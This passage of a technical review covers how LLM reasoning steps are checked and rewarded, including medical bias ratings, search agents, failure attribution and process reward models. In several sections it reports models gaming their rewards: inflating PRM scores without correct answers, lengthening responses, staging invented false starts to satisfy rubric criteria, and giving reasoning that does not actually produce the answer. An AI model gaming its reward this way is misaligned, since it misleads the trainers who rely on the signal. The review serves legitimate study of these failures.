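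Pronesti and colleagues report that 89.5% of the model's ratings were coherent, 87.9% were correct, and 75.0% were both. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because if the first two are right, at least 89.5 + 87.9 − 100 = 77.4% of the ratings must have been both.

In September 2026, a new benchmark tested coherence on RoB 2 itself. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, who are not the team behind pessimistic verification, had ten models complete 626 assessments with 22 questions each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall:

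| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| Answers or skips each conditional question as the tree requires | 98.9% |
| Gives the domain rating that follows from its answers | 87.6% |
| Gives an overall rating that matches its worst domain | 99.6% |
| Completes the whole assessment without any deviation | 45.1% |

All four checks concern consistency. A model could wrongly answer that the 1948 trial was properly randomised and still pass every one of them.

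The last figure is low mostly because of the second domain, which covers departures from the intended treatment. Gemini's rating followed from its answers 95.1%, 58.5%, 87.9%, 97.5% and 99.1% of the time in the five domains, and multiplying these gives 47%. Without the second domain, the product would be 81%. This explanation is simpler than that of Huang and colleagues, who attribute the low figure to errors that compound through the chain of reasoning.

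The scoring of that domain is open to question. In one printed example, Gemini answered that patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, that no departures arose because of the trial, and that the analysis was appropriate, and it rated the domain as low risk. Huang and colleagues count this as an error and give "some concerns" as the right rating, but Cochrane's table gives low risk for these answers.

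The mistake may be confined to the example. When a program applied the benchmark's tree to Gemini's answers in this domain, the result matched the experts' rating 67.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for Gemini's own ratings. A badly wrong tree would probably have done worse. A second example is also doubtful. Gemini's overall rating of high risk after "some concerns" in four domains is presented as an error, but the official guidance permits that rating.

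The benchmark's most practical result is the same comparison across all five domains. It gives the percentage of domain ratings that matched the experts' ratings, first when the model chose the rating and then when a program derived it from the model's answers.

| Model | Model's own rating | Rating derived by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
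| GPT-5.1 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.9 | 58.4 |

A language model has little reason to apply a decision tree that a few lines of code can apply perfectly. Weaker models gain most when code takes over this step. But even in the best result, 29% of ratings disagree with the experts' ratings. Applying the tree more carefully can't reduce that, so the disagreement must come from the answers fed into it or from the experts' own ratings, which other experts might dispute.

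Huang and colleagues also tested whether models base their ratings on the right evidence, using 1,048 ratings made with the older tool. Each model had to cite the sentences that supported its rating. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of sentences that both the model and the expert cited by the number that either cited. They called a rating a blind guess if it was right but the overlap was below 0.8. Between 32% and 48% of all responses fell into this category, depending on the model.

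The 0.8 threshold is very strict. If the expert cites one sentence and the model cites the same sentence plus another, the overlap is 0.5 and the model's correct rating counts as a blind guess. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of blind guesses was 46.3% at 0.8 but only 3.1% at 0.1, so in nearly all of these cases it had cited some of the expert's evidence.

The expert doesn't always choose the best sentence either. In one example, about missing data in a trial of treatments for a skin disease, the stored evidence is a sentence about how many patients the researchers decided to recruit. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead cited two sentences about how they filled in missing data and which patients they included in the analysis. It gave the right rating, and its evidence was more relevant than the expert's, but the benchmark counts the response as a blind guess.

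## Agents that search and use tools: checkable actions and judged choices

The models that rated trials for bias were given a report to read, but an agent has to find its own evidence. An agent is a language model that takes an action, such as a search or a calculation, reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating this until it gives an answer. Each step therefore involves a choice as well as a claim. A program can usually check whether the agent carried out an action properly, but not whether the action was a good choice.

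### One clinical question from search to answer

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer medical exam questions by searching a library of articles, textbooks and guidelines. In one question, a 12-year-old has four pale, numb patches of skin, which suggests leprosy, and the model must choose a treatment. According to the passages it finds, patients with six or more patches have the multibacillary form, which is treated with rifampicin, dapsone and clofazimine. A patient with four has the paucibacillary form, which is treated with only rifampicin and dapsone.

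| Step | What a program can decide | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | Whether the agent wrote a question before searching | Whether it noticed that the number of patches matters |
| Search | Whether the call is well formed and returns results | Whether this was the right search |
| Read | Whether the cited passage exists and contains the number six | Whether the passage supports the agent's claim |
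| Appraise | Who published the source, and when | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| Apply | Whether four is less than six | Whether the rule suits this child |
| Answer | Whether the chosen option matches the stored one | Whether the agent knew enough to stop |

A run can pass every check in the middle column and still give outdated advice. In the paper's example of a good response, the agent chooses two drugs and cites passages that support this choice. But in 2018 the World Health Organization began recommending all three drugs for both forms, with a shorter course for the paucibacillary one. The agent's citations are real and its numbers match, and its answer would be correct under an exam key based on the older guidance. A program could flag an old source, but someone has to decide whether the newer advice should replace the old.

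### A valid action and a good choice

In another of the paper's examples, a hospital patient has a lung infection, and the model must count how many criteria the patient meets for SIRS, an inflammatory reaction throughout the body. One model searched for the exact thresholds for temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. Another searched for the symptoms and treatment of the infection. Both searches are valid actions, but only the first is a good choice. A program could rank the possible moves in the puzzles with a solver, but no such program exists for searches.

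Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge these choices in *ToolComp*, a benchmark of 485 problems that require several tool calls, with 1,731 step labels. Annotators marked a step correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer, and incorrect if it was nonsensical, wrong or unreasonable.

Several actions can pass this test. An agent that needs last Tuesday's temperature in Paris, in Fahrenheit, could get it from a historical weather service or a web search, and convert it with a calculator, Wolfram Alpha or a line of Python. Nath and colleagues deliberately chose tools that overlap in this way. A comparison with a reference trace would reject all but one of these routes. The disadvantage of the test is that annotators may disagree about which actions pass, for example when an action works but is very indirect.

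Annotators separately judged the agent's stated reason, its choice of tool and the input to the tool, so they could accept a weather search but reject the date. They then rewrote whatever was wrong, and the agent continued from the corrected step. Because no step inherited an earlier mistake, this avoided the disagreement over inherited errors in olympiad proofs.

Nath and colleagues used the corrections to test models as judges. They gave each model an original step and an annotator's correction, and asked it to choose the better one. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 80.2%, the highest of the 2024 models they tested. The average was 67.5%, and guessing would give 50%. Judging a step without a correction to compare it with is probably harder.

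They also trained a process reward model (PRM) on labels from GPT-4o instead of people, and used it to pick the best of 30 runs. The PRM picked a run with the right answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for a scorer trained on final answers. With runs from a better agent, the PRM reached 60.3%, about 11 points higher than the other scorer.

However, that lead depended on ranking each run by its highest step score. Ranking by the lowest score, the average or the product gave only 23% to 26%, far below the scorer trained on final answers. Nath and colleagues explain that using the lowest score or the average penalises an agent for mistakes it recovers from. That is plausible, but the highest-scoring step also tended to come late in the run. The PRM's scores may therefore have mainly reflected whether the run ended well, as those of some published PRMs for contest mathematics did.

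### Testing each step against the passages

Judging a step is easier if it makes one claim and the evidence is at hand. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, apply this idea to questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. The model receives ten passages and writes one fact per step, consisting of two things and the relation between them. One question asks for the home city of the newspaper that sponsors a peace initiative edited by Beena Sarwar. The steps could be:

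1. Beena Sarwar is an editor of Aman ki Asha.
2. The Jang group sponsors Aman ki Asha.
3. The Daily Jang is based in Karachi.

A second model, the verifier, checks each step before the first model writes the next. It looks for errors in a fixed order, starting with structural faults, such as a step that repeats an earlier one or doesn't lead towards the answer. It then checks whether the passages support the step, whether any inference is logical and whether the conclusion answers the question. If it finds an error, it explains it and suggests a correction.

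A program could do part of this work, such as finding repeated steps or checking that both names appear in the passages. Deciding whether a passage supports the relation still takes judgement. Here the passages name the Jang group as the sponsor and place the Daily Jang in Karachi, so the reader has to connect the group with the newspaper. Kwon and colleagues used a language model to screen the benchmark questions, and it rejected this one as unverifiable, perhaps because the passages don't state that connection. They consider the rejection a mistake.

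The screening model extracted facts from the passages and looked for a chain of them that led to the stored answer. It found no such chain for 3% to 14% of questions, depending on the dataset. Some of the stored answers were wrong. For example, a passage describes the director of the film *3000 Nights* as Palestinian, but the stored nationality was Lebanese. Another question asks for the film that won Lauren Bacall's husband his only Oscar, but no passage mentions that she was married to Humphrey Bogart. A model that answers *The African Queen* is correct but has used a fact that the passages don't contain.

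On questions that passed the screening, five small and mid-sized models answered 76.7% correctly on average without a verifier and 85.6% with one. When each model checked its own steps instead, the average fell to 75.2%. Self-checking helped the weakest model and hurt the other four.

With the verifier, all five models scored between 84% and 87%, up from between 66% and 81%. Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works with any model. It also suggests that much of the answer came from the verifier, which they had trained on this kind of question. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.9% when the verifier only explained each error and 85.4% when it only suggested corrections. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained about three points on 300 questions each.

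In a further test, Kwon and colleagues removed a passage that the answer required and trained the verifier to notice the gap and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it, so the queries were clearly good. But every question in this test lacked a passage, so the result doesn't show how often the verifier would search when it already had the passages it needed.

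SAFE also checks whether a claim follows from the passages but not whether the passages are reliable, so it would accept the two-drug treatment for leprosy if an old guideline supported it.

### Scoring a step only on what applies to it

Zhang and colleagues (not the Qwen researchers of the same name) included the quality of the evidence in their training signal. They took five stages from evidence-based medicine: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess. Working with clinicians, they wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria for these stages and tested them on 300 sample runs. A program merged criteria that nearly always agreed, dropped those that almost every step passed or failed, and flagged those that rarely applied for rewriting. The final set, edited by a medical expert, had 15 criteria, three for each stage.

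A simple rule decides which criteria apply to a step:

| If the step | Score it on |
|---|---|
| Is the first in the run | Ask |
| Is a search | Acquire |
| Follows a search that returned results | Appraise and apply |
| Gives the answer | Assess |

A step can meet several of these conditions. If an agent answers the leprosy question after one search, the search is its first step and is scored on asking and acquiring. The answer is scored on appraising, applying and assessing. The criterion that a new search makes progress on the previous one doesn't apply, because there was only one search. A fixed rule determines which criteria apply, but a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, decides whether the step meets each one.

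Some criteria are much easier to meet than others, so the method compares each verdict with the average for similar steps. A step therefore gains little by meeting a criterion that nearly all similar steps meet. If 90% of similar steps meet a criterion, a step scores 0.1 for meeting it and −0.9 for failing it. If only 20% do, the scores are 0.8 and −0.2. The method then combines these scores.

The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3.

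| Training signal | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Outcome reward and criteria scored for the whole run | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Outcome reward and criteria scored for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Scoring the whole run on the same criteria added almost nothing. A good first search could lose credit because the model later misread what it found. Scoring each step helped less when the models had first learned to imitate runs by DeepSeek-R1, beating the outcome reward by 1.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger.

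Several of the criteria reward a way of writing as much as good reasoning. To pass the check against settling on an answer too early, a model must visibly propose a wrong answer, find evidence against it and change its answer. A model therefore fails this criterion if it immediately recognises the paucibacillary form, but can pass by inventing a false start. This may partly explain the low scores for the assessing stage, which were 19.1% for the larger trained model and 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while making unsupported claims.

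### A judge that changed its verdict

In *CoT-Factory* (November 2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues reported a more basic problem with judged labels. Their recorded agent runs contained actions but no reasoning, because the companies behind the best models often hide it. They trained a model to write the missing reasoning for each action and needed a way to reject bad attempts. When they asked a language model to judge the same free-form reasoning repeatedly, it sometimes accepted it and sometimes reported invented facts. They give no figure for how often this happened.

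Free-form reasoning mixes observations, explanations and intentions, so a judge may notice different parts of it each time. Zhu and colleagues had a model split the reasoning into units before judging it. Each unit has a type (problem or plan), a statement and any analysis that supports it. For the leprosy question, the units might be:

| Type | Statement | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The child has the paucibacillary form | Four patches is below the limit of six |
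| Plan | Search for the doses for a child | The passages so far cover only adults |

The judge checks each unit against the recorded run. It looks for claims the record doesn't support, mistakes in facts or arithmetic, and plans that describe a hoped-for result as if it had already happened. The plan in the table would fail if it included a claim that the search had confirmed the doses. The reasoning passes only if every unit passes and together they could reasonably lead to the recorded action.

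Zhu and colleagues then trained an agent on the reasoning that passed and tested it on 50 computer tasks, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in 31.3% of attempts with no judge, 30.6% with the ordinary judge and 37.3% with the structured one. The structured judge's advantage over the ordinary one is about ten attempts out of 150, so its size is uncertain. The researchers didn't report whether the structured judge gives the same verdict on the same reasoning twice, which would test the remedy more directly.

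### Errors that experts marked outside mathematics

Experts also disagree about reasoning in words. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of solutions with expert-marked errors in medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. In the part on surgery, two doctors read 2,383 sentences from arguments written by language models. Neither objected to 1,306, both objected to 598, and only one objected to the other 479, which the dataset labels ambiguous.

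The doctors therefore agreed on 80% of sentences. These counts give a Cohen's kappa between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on how the 479 objections were divided between the doctors. Recchia and colleagues left the ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so scores on the dataset describe the clearer cases. Doubtful steps can be left out of a training signal only if someone has already found them.

They also separated detecting an error from identifying it. The table shows how often experts correctly judged whether a solution or sentence was flawed and, when it was flawed, how often they named the same error as the reference expert.

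| Material | Flawed or not | Same error named |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical exam questions | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Legal arguments | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Arguments about surgery | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar | 92.3% | 86.7% |

The surgery figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians and cover only 39 flawed sentences, while the other figures come from single experts. A language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Even with these limits, the legal result is notable because the expert recognised about 82% of the flawed sentences but named the same error in only 59%.

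The medical questions were especially hard because Recchia and colleagues had mostly chosen ones that GPT-4 got wrong. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the key, and the researchers set those questions aside. It isn't clear whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differ.

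Models had the same difficulty naming errors. GPT-4o was nearly as good as the best models of early 2025 at telling whether a solution was flawed, but much worse at identifying the flaw. The best models matched or beat the individual experts on most of the material, though not on Lojban.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Another difficulty with an agent's run is that several choices may contribute to a failure. Suppose the agent with the leprosy question searches only for "leprosy treatment" and finds a passage about adults with the multibacillary form. It prescribes the adult course without noticing that the passage is about a different kind of patient. The search was too broad, and the agent read the passage carelessly and answered too soon.

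Researchers define the failing step in different ways. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the earliest step whose error causes the failure, which here is probably the search. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. The agent could have searched again at any time before it answered, so by that definition the failing step is the answer. In their own example, they attribute the failure to a fact-checking part of the system that misses a fact another part invented.

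Chen and colleagues had experts label 220 failed runs. Before the experts discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.64 on which step failed and 0.72 on which part of the system was responsible, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Models found the labelled step in 30.3% of runs when they could see everything each part of the system had received and produced, and in about 17% when they could see only what each part had produced. Letting them rerun the system from a suspected step raised the figure to 33.3%.

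Newer models do better but still miss the decisive step in about half of failed runs. In *CatchBench* (August 2026), GPT-5.5 named it in 45.2% of them, compared with 21.1% for the best method that used only the structure of the run. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

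Strong models often disagree with each other too. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the root cause of 1,496 failures. All three models agreed on 766, and two of the three agreed on another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384, about a quarter. Part of any score may also come from guessing where errors usually occur, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measures how far a method improves on a guess based only on position.

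An error can also become visible long after the step that caused it. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore check whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can follow from it. They then rewrite the suspected steps to see which repair removes the problem. With four models, the method found the first error in 68% to 81% of flawed solutions to school mathematics problems, but in only 27% to 42% of flawed medical reasoning. When the same models read the whole medical argument at once, they found the first error in 12% to 45% of cases. The model that reached 45% did so by flagging errors too readily, and it accepted only a third of the sound arguments.

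Some researchers no longer require a single answer. According to *DeFA* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro accepts more than one failing step for some runs. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators marked every step that contributed to a failure. In the leprosy run, they could mark the broad search, the careless reading and the early answer without deciding which was decisive.

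## Combining checked and judged steps in one training signal

When a run mixes checked actions with judged choices, the reward designer has to decide how much weight to give the judge's opinion relative to an exact check. The right weight depends on how often the judge is wrong and what kind of mistakes it makes.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 5% of a model's steps are flawed, and that a learned judge catches 60% of the flawed steps and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are flawed, and the judge flags 30 of them. It also flags about 48 of the 950 sound steps. Only 30 of its 78 flags are right, or about 39%. If π is the share of steps that are flawed, s the share of flawed steps caught and f the share of sound steps wrongly flagged, then

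share of flags that are right = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

| Flawed steps | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 75% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 11% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. As training makes flawed steps rarer, a larger share of its flags will be wrong.

Some real judges are worse than this one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that the Qwen team's filtered process reward model (PRM) passed 95.4% of the sound steps in the PRMBench benchmark but caught only 30.7% of the flawed ones. At those rates, if 5% of steps were flawed, about a quarter of the steps it flagged would actually be flawed. This PRM's training used consensus filtering, which removes some bad labels but evidently leaves many errors.

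Errors also accumulate over a solution. If the imaginary judge's errors are independent, a sound ten-step solution has about a 60% chance of getting no flags (0.95^10). With one flawed step, the chance is about 25% (0.4 × 0.95^9). Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge may wrongly flag some notation every time it appears, which concentrates the false flags in fewer solutions.

### Why equal weights mislead

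Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and another 1 if the judge flags no step. In GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, attempts that earn more than the average for their problem become more likely. Here are four attempts at one problem:

| Attempt | Exact check | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no flags | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right answer, no flags | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right answer, one false flag | 1 | 0 | 1 |
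| Wrong answer, flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 1.25, so training makes the third attempt less likely even though it is sound. With the exact check alone, the attempt would have scored 1 against an average of 0.75, and training would have made it more likely. Training would often make sound solutions less likely in this way, since 40% of sound ten-step solutions get at least one false flag.

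The result is worse if each step's verdict counts as much as the exact check. A wrong solution with ten unflagged steps then scores 10, while a correct ten-step solution with two false flags scores 9. Weights that adapt during training, as in the chess experiments, can worsen this by shifting towards the least reliable reference.

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) tests several values of a weight, α, on mathematics. The reward is α times the exact check plus (1 − α) times a process reward model (PRM) score between 0 and 1. A right answer is certain to earn more than a wrong one only if α is above 0.5. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

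| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact check only | 37.4% |
| PRM only | 36.4% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.2 | 36.0% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.8 | 39.5% |
| Exact check first, then PRM (G3PO) | 42.1% |

At equal weights, the PRM added almost nothing.

### Ranking by the exact check first

G3PO ranks the attempts at a problem by the exact check and uses the PRM only to order attempts with the same result. If an attempt has rank ρ among G attempts, its advantage is

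A = 2 − 4·(ρ − 1) / (G − 1)

Training makes an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A wrong attempt cannot rank above a right one, however high its PRM score.

Under this rule, training can still discourage right answers. If seven of eight attempts are right, those ranked fifth to seventh have advantages of −0.29, −0.86 and −1.43, only because of their PRM scores. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the update depends only on the PRM scores. The rule also treats the exact check as always correct, so if the program wrongly rejects a right answer, as can happen with an equivalent formula, that attempt ranks below every accepted one. In a weighted sum, a good PRM score could partly offset the mistake.

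The gains were smaller in medicine. Average accuracy on medical questions rose from 62.7% with the exact check alone to 65.2%, and on risk-of-bias ratings from 57.7% to 59.5%. Rewards for matching stored answers at each step raised accuracy on the ratings slightly more, to 60.8%.

Pronesti and colleagues also trained for three times as long on MATH problems. When they simply added the two rewards, the average PRM score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. With G3PO, the PRM score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. Responses became much longer in both cases. G3PO, which puts the exact check first, limited the damage from reward hacking but did not prevent it.

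### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, restrict the PRM further. They start by observing that, with outcome rewards, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because no attempt is above average. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time (0.95^8). Before training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

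| Results of the attempts | What VeriGate uses |
|---|---|
| Some right, some wrong | Exact check only |
| All wrong | PRM scores |
| All right | Nothing |

When all the attempts are wrong, each step gets the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end. VeriGate compares this sum with the average sum for all steps in all the attempts. The sum credits a step for what it leads to. But if the scores are never negative, it also tends to favour early steps and long solutions, because more scores are added.

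The table gives the small model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PRM only | 10.0% |
| Exact check only | 24.8% |
| Exact check only, improved version of GRPO | 26.6% |
| Exact check, with one PRM score per solution if all are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

When VeriGate used the PRM mattered more than how it divided the PRM's scores among steps. The paper reports a gain of about 20% for this model, which is an average of relative improvements and equals 3.0 percentage points. The 12% gain for a larger model equals 1.6 points. That 12% includes a 50% improvement on AIME 2024, where the model solved one more problem out of 30. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the exact result to the PRM score at every step on all problems, but no weight gave consistent improvements.

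The experiments also show how a model can exploit a PRM. On problems that the model had failed at every attempt, training on the PRM alone quickly raised the PRM score while the share of right answers stayed near zero. This gap isn't conclusive, because right answers stayed rare with every method, but a second PRM that played no part in training provides stronger evidence. Solutions from the model trained on the PRM alone scored 0.51 on that PRM and only 0.03 on the second one. Solutions from the model trained with VeriGate scored 0.20 on the first and 0.14 on the second. Both models solved under 2% of these problems. Wrong answers with high PRM scores also tended to be longer and to repeat stock words.

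### Adding exact checks, then judging right answers

Another way to learn from failed attempts is to add exact checks before the final answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, do this in the first of two training stages. A language model breaks each problem into sub-questions with stored answers that the model in training can't see. If fewer than half of its attempts at a problem succeed, it tries again with the sub-questions. Its reward is then

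R = 0.5 · (share of sub-questions right before the first mistake) + 0.5 · (1 if everything is right, otherwise 0)

For the problem about a rectangle inside a circle, the sub-questions could ask for the diagonal (10) and the circle's area (25π). A model earns 0.25 if it gets only the diagonal right, and nothing if it gets the diagonal wrong, even if it guesses the area correctly.

The second stage uses the original problems. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however good its steps are. If the answer is right, a language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward rises with the share of useful steps and falls with the shares of the other four types. It also falls, more gently, as the number of steps increases.

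On four science and mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 55.8% with an outcome reward, 65.9% after the first stage and 66.4% after the second. Nearly all of the improvement came from the extra exact checks in the first stage, while judging the steps in the second shortened the responses by 16%. With a different set of training problems, the second stage added 2.4 points. Mixing the two rewards from the start gave only 61.0%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the judge having too few right answers to compare early in training.

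A model generated the stored sub-answers, as with the step answers for risk of bias, so these checks are only as accurate as that model's answers. People checked 200 of the decompositions and confirmed that the sub-questions led towards the main question.

### Tying each criterion to a step

A judge can also give better feedback if it identifies the step that each verdict is about. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the steps of 1,000 solutions. It judged 18.2% of the steps to be wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% to be sound in solutions with wrong answers. If every step in a solution gets the same reward, training therefore encourages many wrong steps and discourages many sound ones.

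GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each training problem by comparing right and wrong attempts. For the rectangle problem, a rubric might reward using Pythagoras's theorem to find the diagonal, penalise treating the diagonal as the radius, and give a bonus for checking the area another way. During training, a smaller model decides whether each criterion applies and to which step. The method compares each step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in other attempts and adds the result to the solution's advantage from the exact check.

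A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 72.5% accuracy on six benchmarks when trained with a rubric that scored steps separately, compared with 69.0% when the rubric gave one score for the whole solution and 67.3% for the best outcome-only training. With step scores, 26.5% of responses to AIME 2025 problems fell into loops of repeated checking, compared with 48.1% with a single score.

Xie and colleagues claim that a model can't raise its overall advantage by gaming the rubric because they calculate the rubric and exact-check parts separately. But they then add the two parts together, so a higher rubric score still raises the total and can outweigh the exact check. Calculating them separately raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. It's also unclear whether step 3 of one solution should be compared with step 3 of another, since the two steps may do different things.

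### False passes and false flags

The paper on PRM bias, by a team that overlaps with VeriGate's, argues that false passes do more harm than false flags. Suppose a judge approves or rejects whole solutions, and we pick one that it approved. If a share p of the solutions are right and the judge passes a share α of the wrong ones but never rejects a right one, then with many attempts the chance of picking a right solution approaches

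p / (p + (1 − p)·α)

If one solution in five is right, and the judge passes all the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones, a solution that passes has a 50% chance of being right, and more attempts can't raise that chance. A judge whose only error is rejecting right solutions just slows the search, as with the olympiad proofs.

When a judge makes both mistakes, as real judges do, false flags also lower the limit. If the judge in the example also rejects 40% of the right solutions, the chance falls from 50% to 37.5%, because fewer right solutions remain alongside the same number of wrong ones. False flags can do more direct harm in training by making sound reasoning less likely.

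Agrawal and colleagues designed the PRISM training method to reduce false passes. It trains a PRM to score a sound step above a flawed one that continues from the same point in a solution. Some of the flawed examples are steps moved forward from later in the same solution, which may be true but come too early. On PRMBench, the share of flawed steps that passed fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of sound steps wrongly flagged rose from 4.3% to 12.7%.

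Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. If 5% of steps are flawed, the share of correct flags would fall from about 27% to 18%. If errors are independent, a sound ten-step solution would receive no flags about 26% of the time, down from 65%. PRISM is better suited to a search where losing some good solutions is acceptable than to a reward that penalises every flagged step.

Improving the PRM did help when a small model trained on the PRM alone. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 10.0% to 13.0%, mostly because of gains on one set of school problems. The baseline scores are identical to those in the VeriGate paper, where training on the exact check alone reached 24.8%. When an exact check was available, using it helped far more than improving the PRM.

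### The case for leaving step rewards out

*DeepSeek-R1* reaches a similar conclusion about learned judges. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks, even for scoring final answers, because of reward hacking and because retraining the reward model to keep up would take a lot of computing and complicate the process. For general questions without an exact check, they used learned rewards, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement-learning stage, since longer use could lead to reward hacking.

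*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that the failed experiment with process reward models (PRMs) took place early in the project. PRMs have improved since. Still, the outcome reward also accounted for most of the improvement in the risk-of-bias experiments.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a theoretical argument. Suppose each step has a hidden reward, and a learner sees only the total for each recorded attempt. The learner can look for a rule that assigns rewards to steps so that they add up to the recorded totals, then train on those rewards as if someone had supplied them. Up to a constant factor, the error in estimating how well a new policy would do is at most

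H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, |R| the number of possible rules and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts did. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy. The requirement grows quickly, but not exponentially.

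The guarantee is of little use when C is very large, which happens if the recorded attempts almost never include a step that a good solution needs. This is likely on problems where every attempt fails. Another limit is that the theorem is about the total reward, so if that reward depends only on the final answer, the theorem doesn't show that the steps will be sound.

Jia and colleagues also show how to derive good step rewards from continuations. Rewarding the change in the share of continuations that succeed after a step avoids the misleading rewards that the share itself can give. For example, a step that leaves the chance of success at 0.5 would earn 0 based on the change, but 0.5 based on the share.

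### Right answers with reasoning that doesn't matter

As in the chess experiments, outcome rewards can improve answers without improving the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut its reasoning short at each point and measured how much this changed the probability of its answer. If the probability hardly changes, the reasoning has little influence on the answer. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, with and without the question. If GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, the reasoning alone is enough to identify that answer.

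During training, the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix task, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

On the tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. These results may therefore not apply to hard mathematics, where a model probably needs to write out its work. They do show that a right answer isn't evidence that the written steps produced it. A little training on good examples beforehand raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them and kept accuracy about the same.

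### Where to inspect a long solution

Outcome rewards also become less informative as solutions get longer. In *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), the analysis covers factories as well as language models. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, because both can lead to similar situations. If a fraction η of the signal survives each step, only η^k remains after k steps. In simplified form, final results can identify good and bad steps up to a distance of about

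ln(n · Δ²) / ln(1/η)

where n is the number of finished attempts and Δ² is the strength of the signal at the start. With 10,000 attempts, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, this distance is 47 steps. Ten times as many attempts would add only about 14. Sampling many continuations from the same point also helps less than it seems to, because their results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, any number of continuations is worth at most five independent ones.

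This doesn't contradict the theorem by Jia and colleagues, because C grows exponentially with the number of steps in Emadi's setting.

The signal weakens with each step, and an inspection partway through resets it to full strength. If all steps weaken the signal equally, evenly spaced inspections are best for the step that is hardest to evaluate. Otherwise, each inspection should come as late as possible while enough signal remains. For example, if at least 40% of the signal must survive, inspections can be eight steps apart where each step preserves 90% of the remaining signal, but only two steps apart where each preserves 70%.

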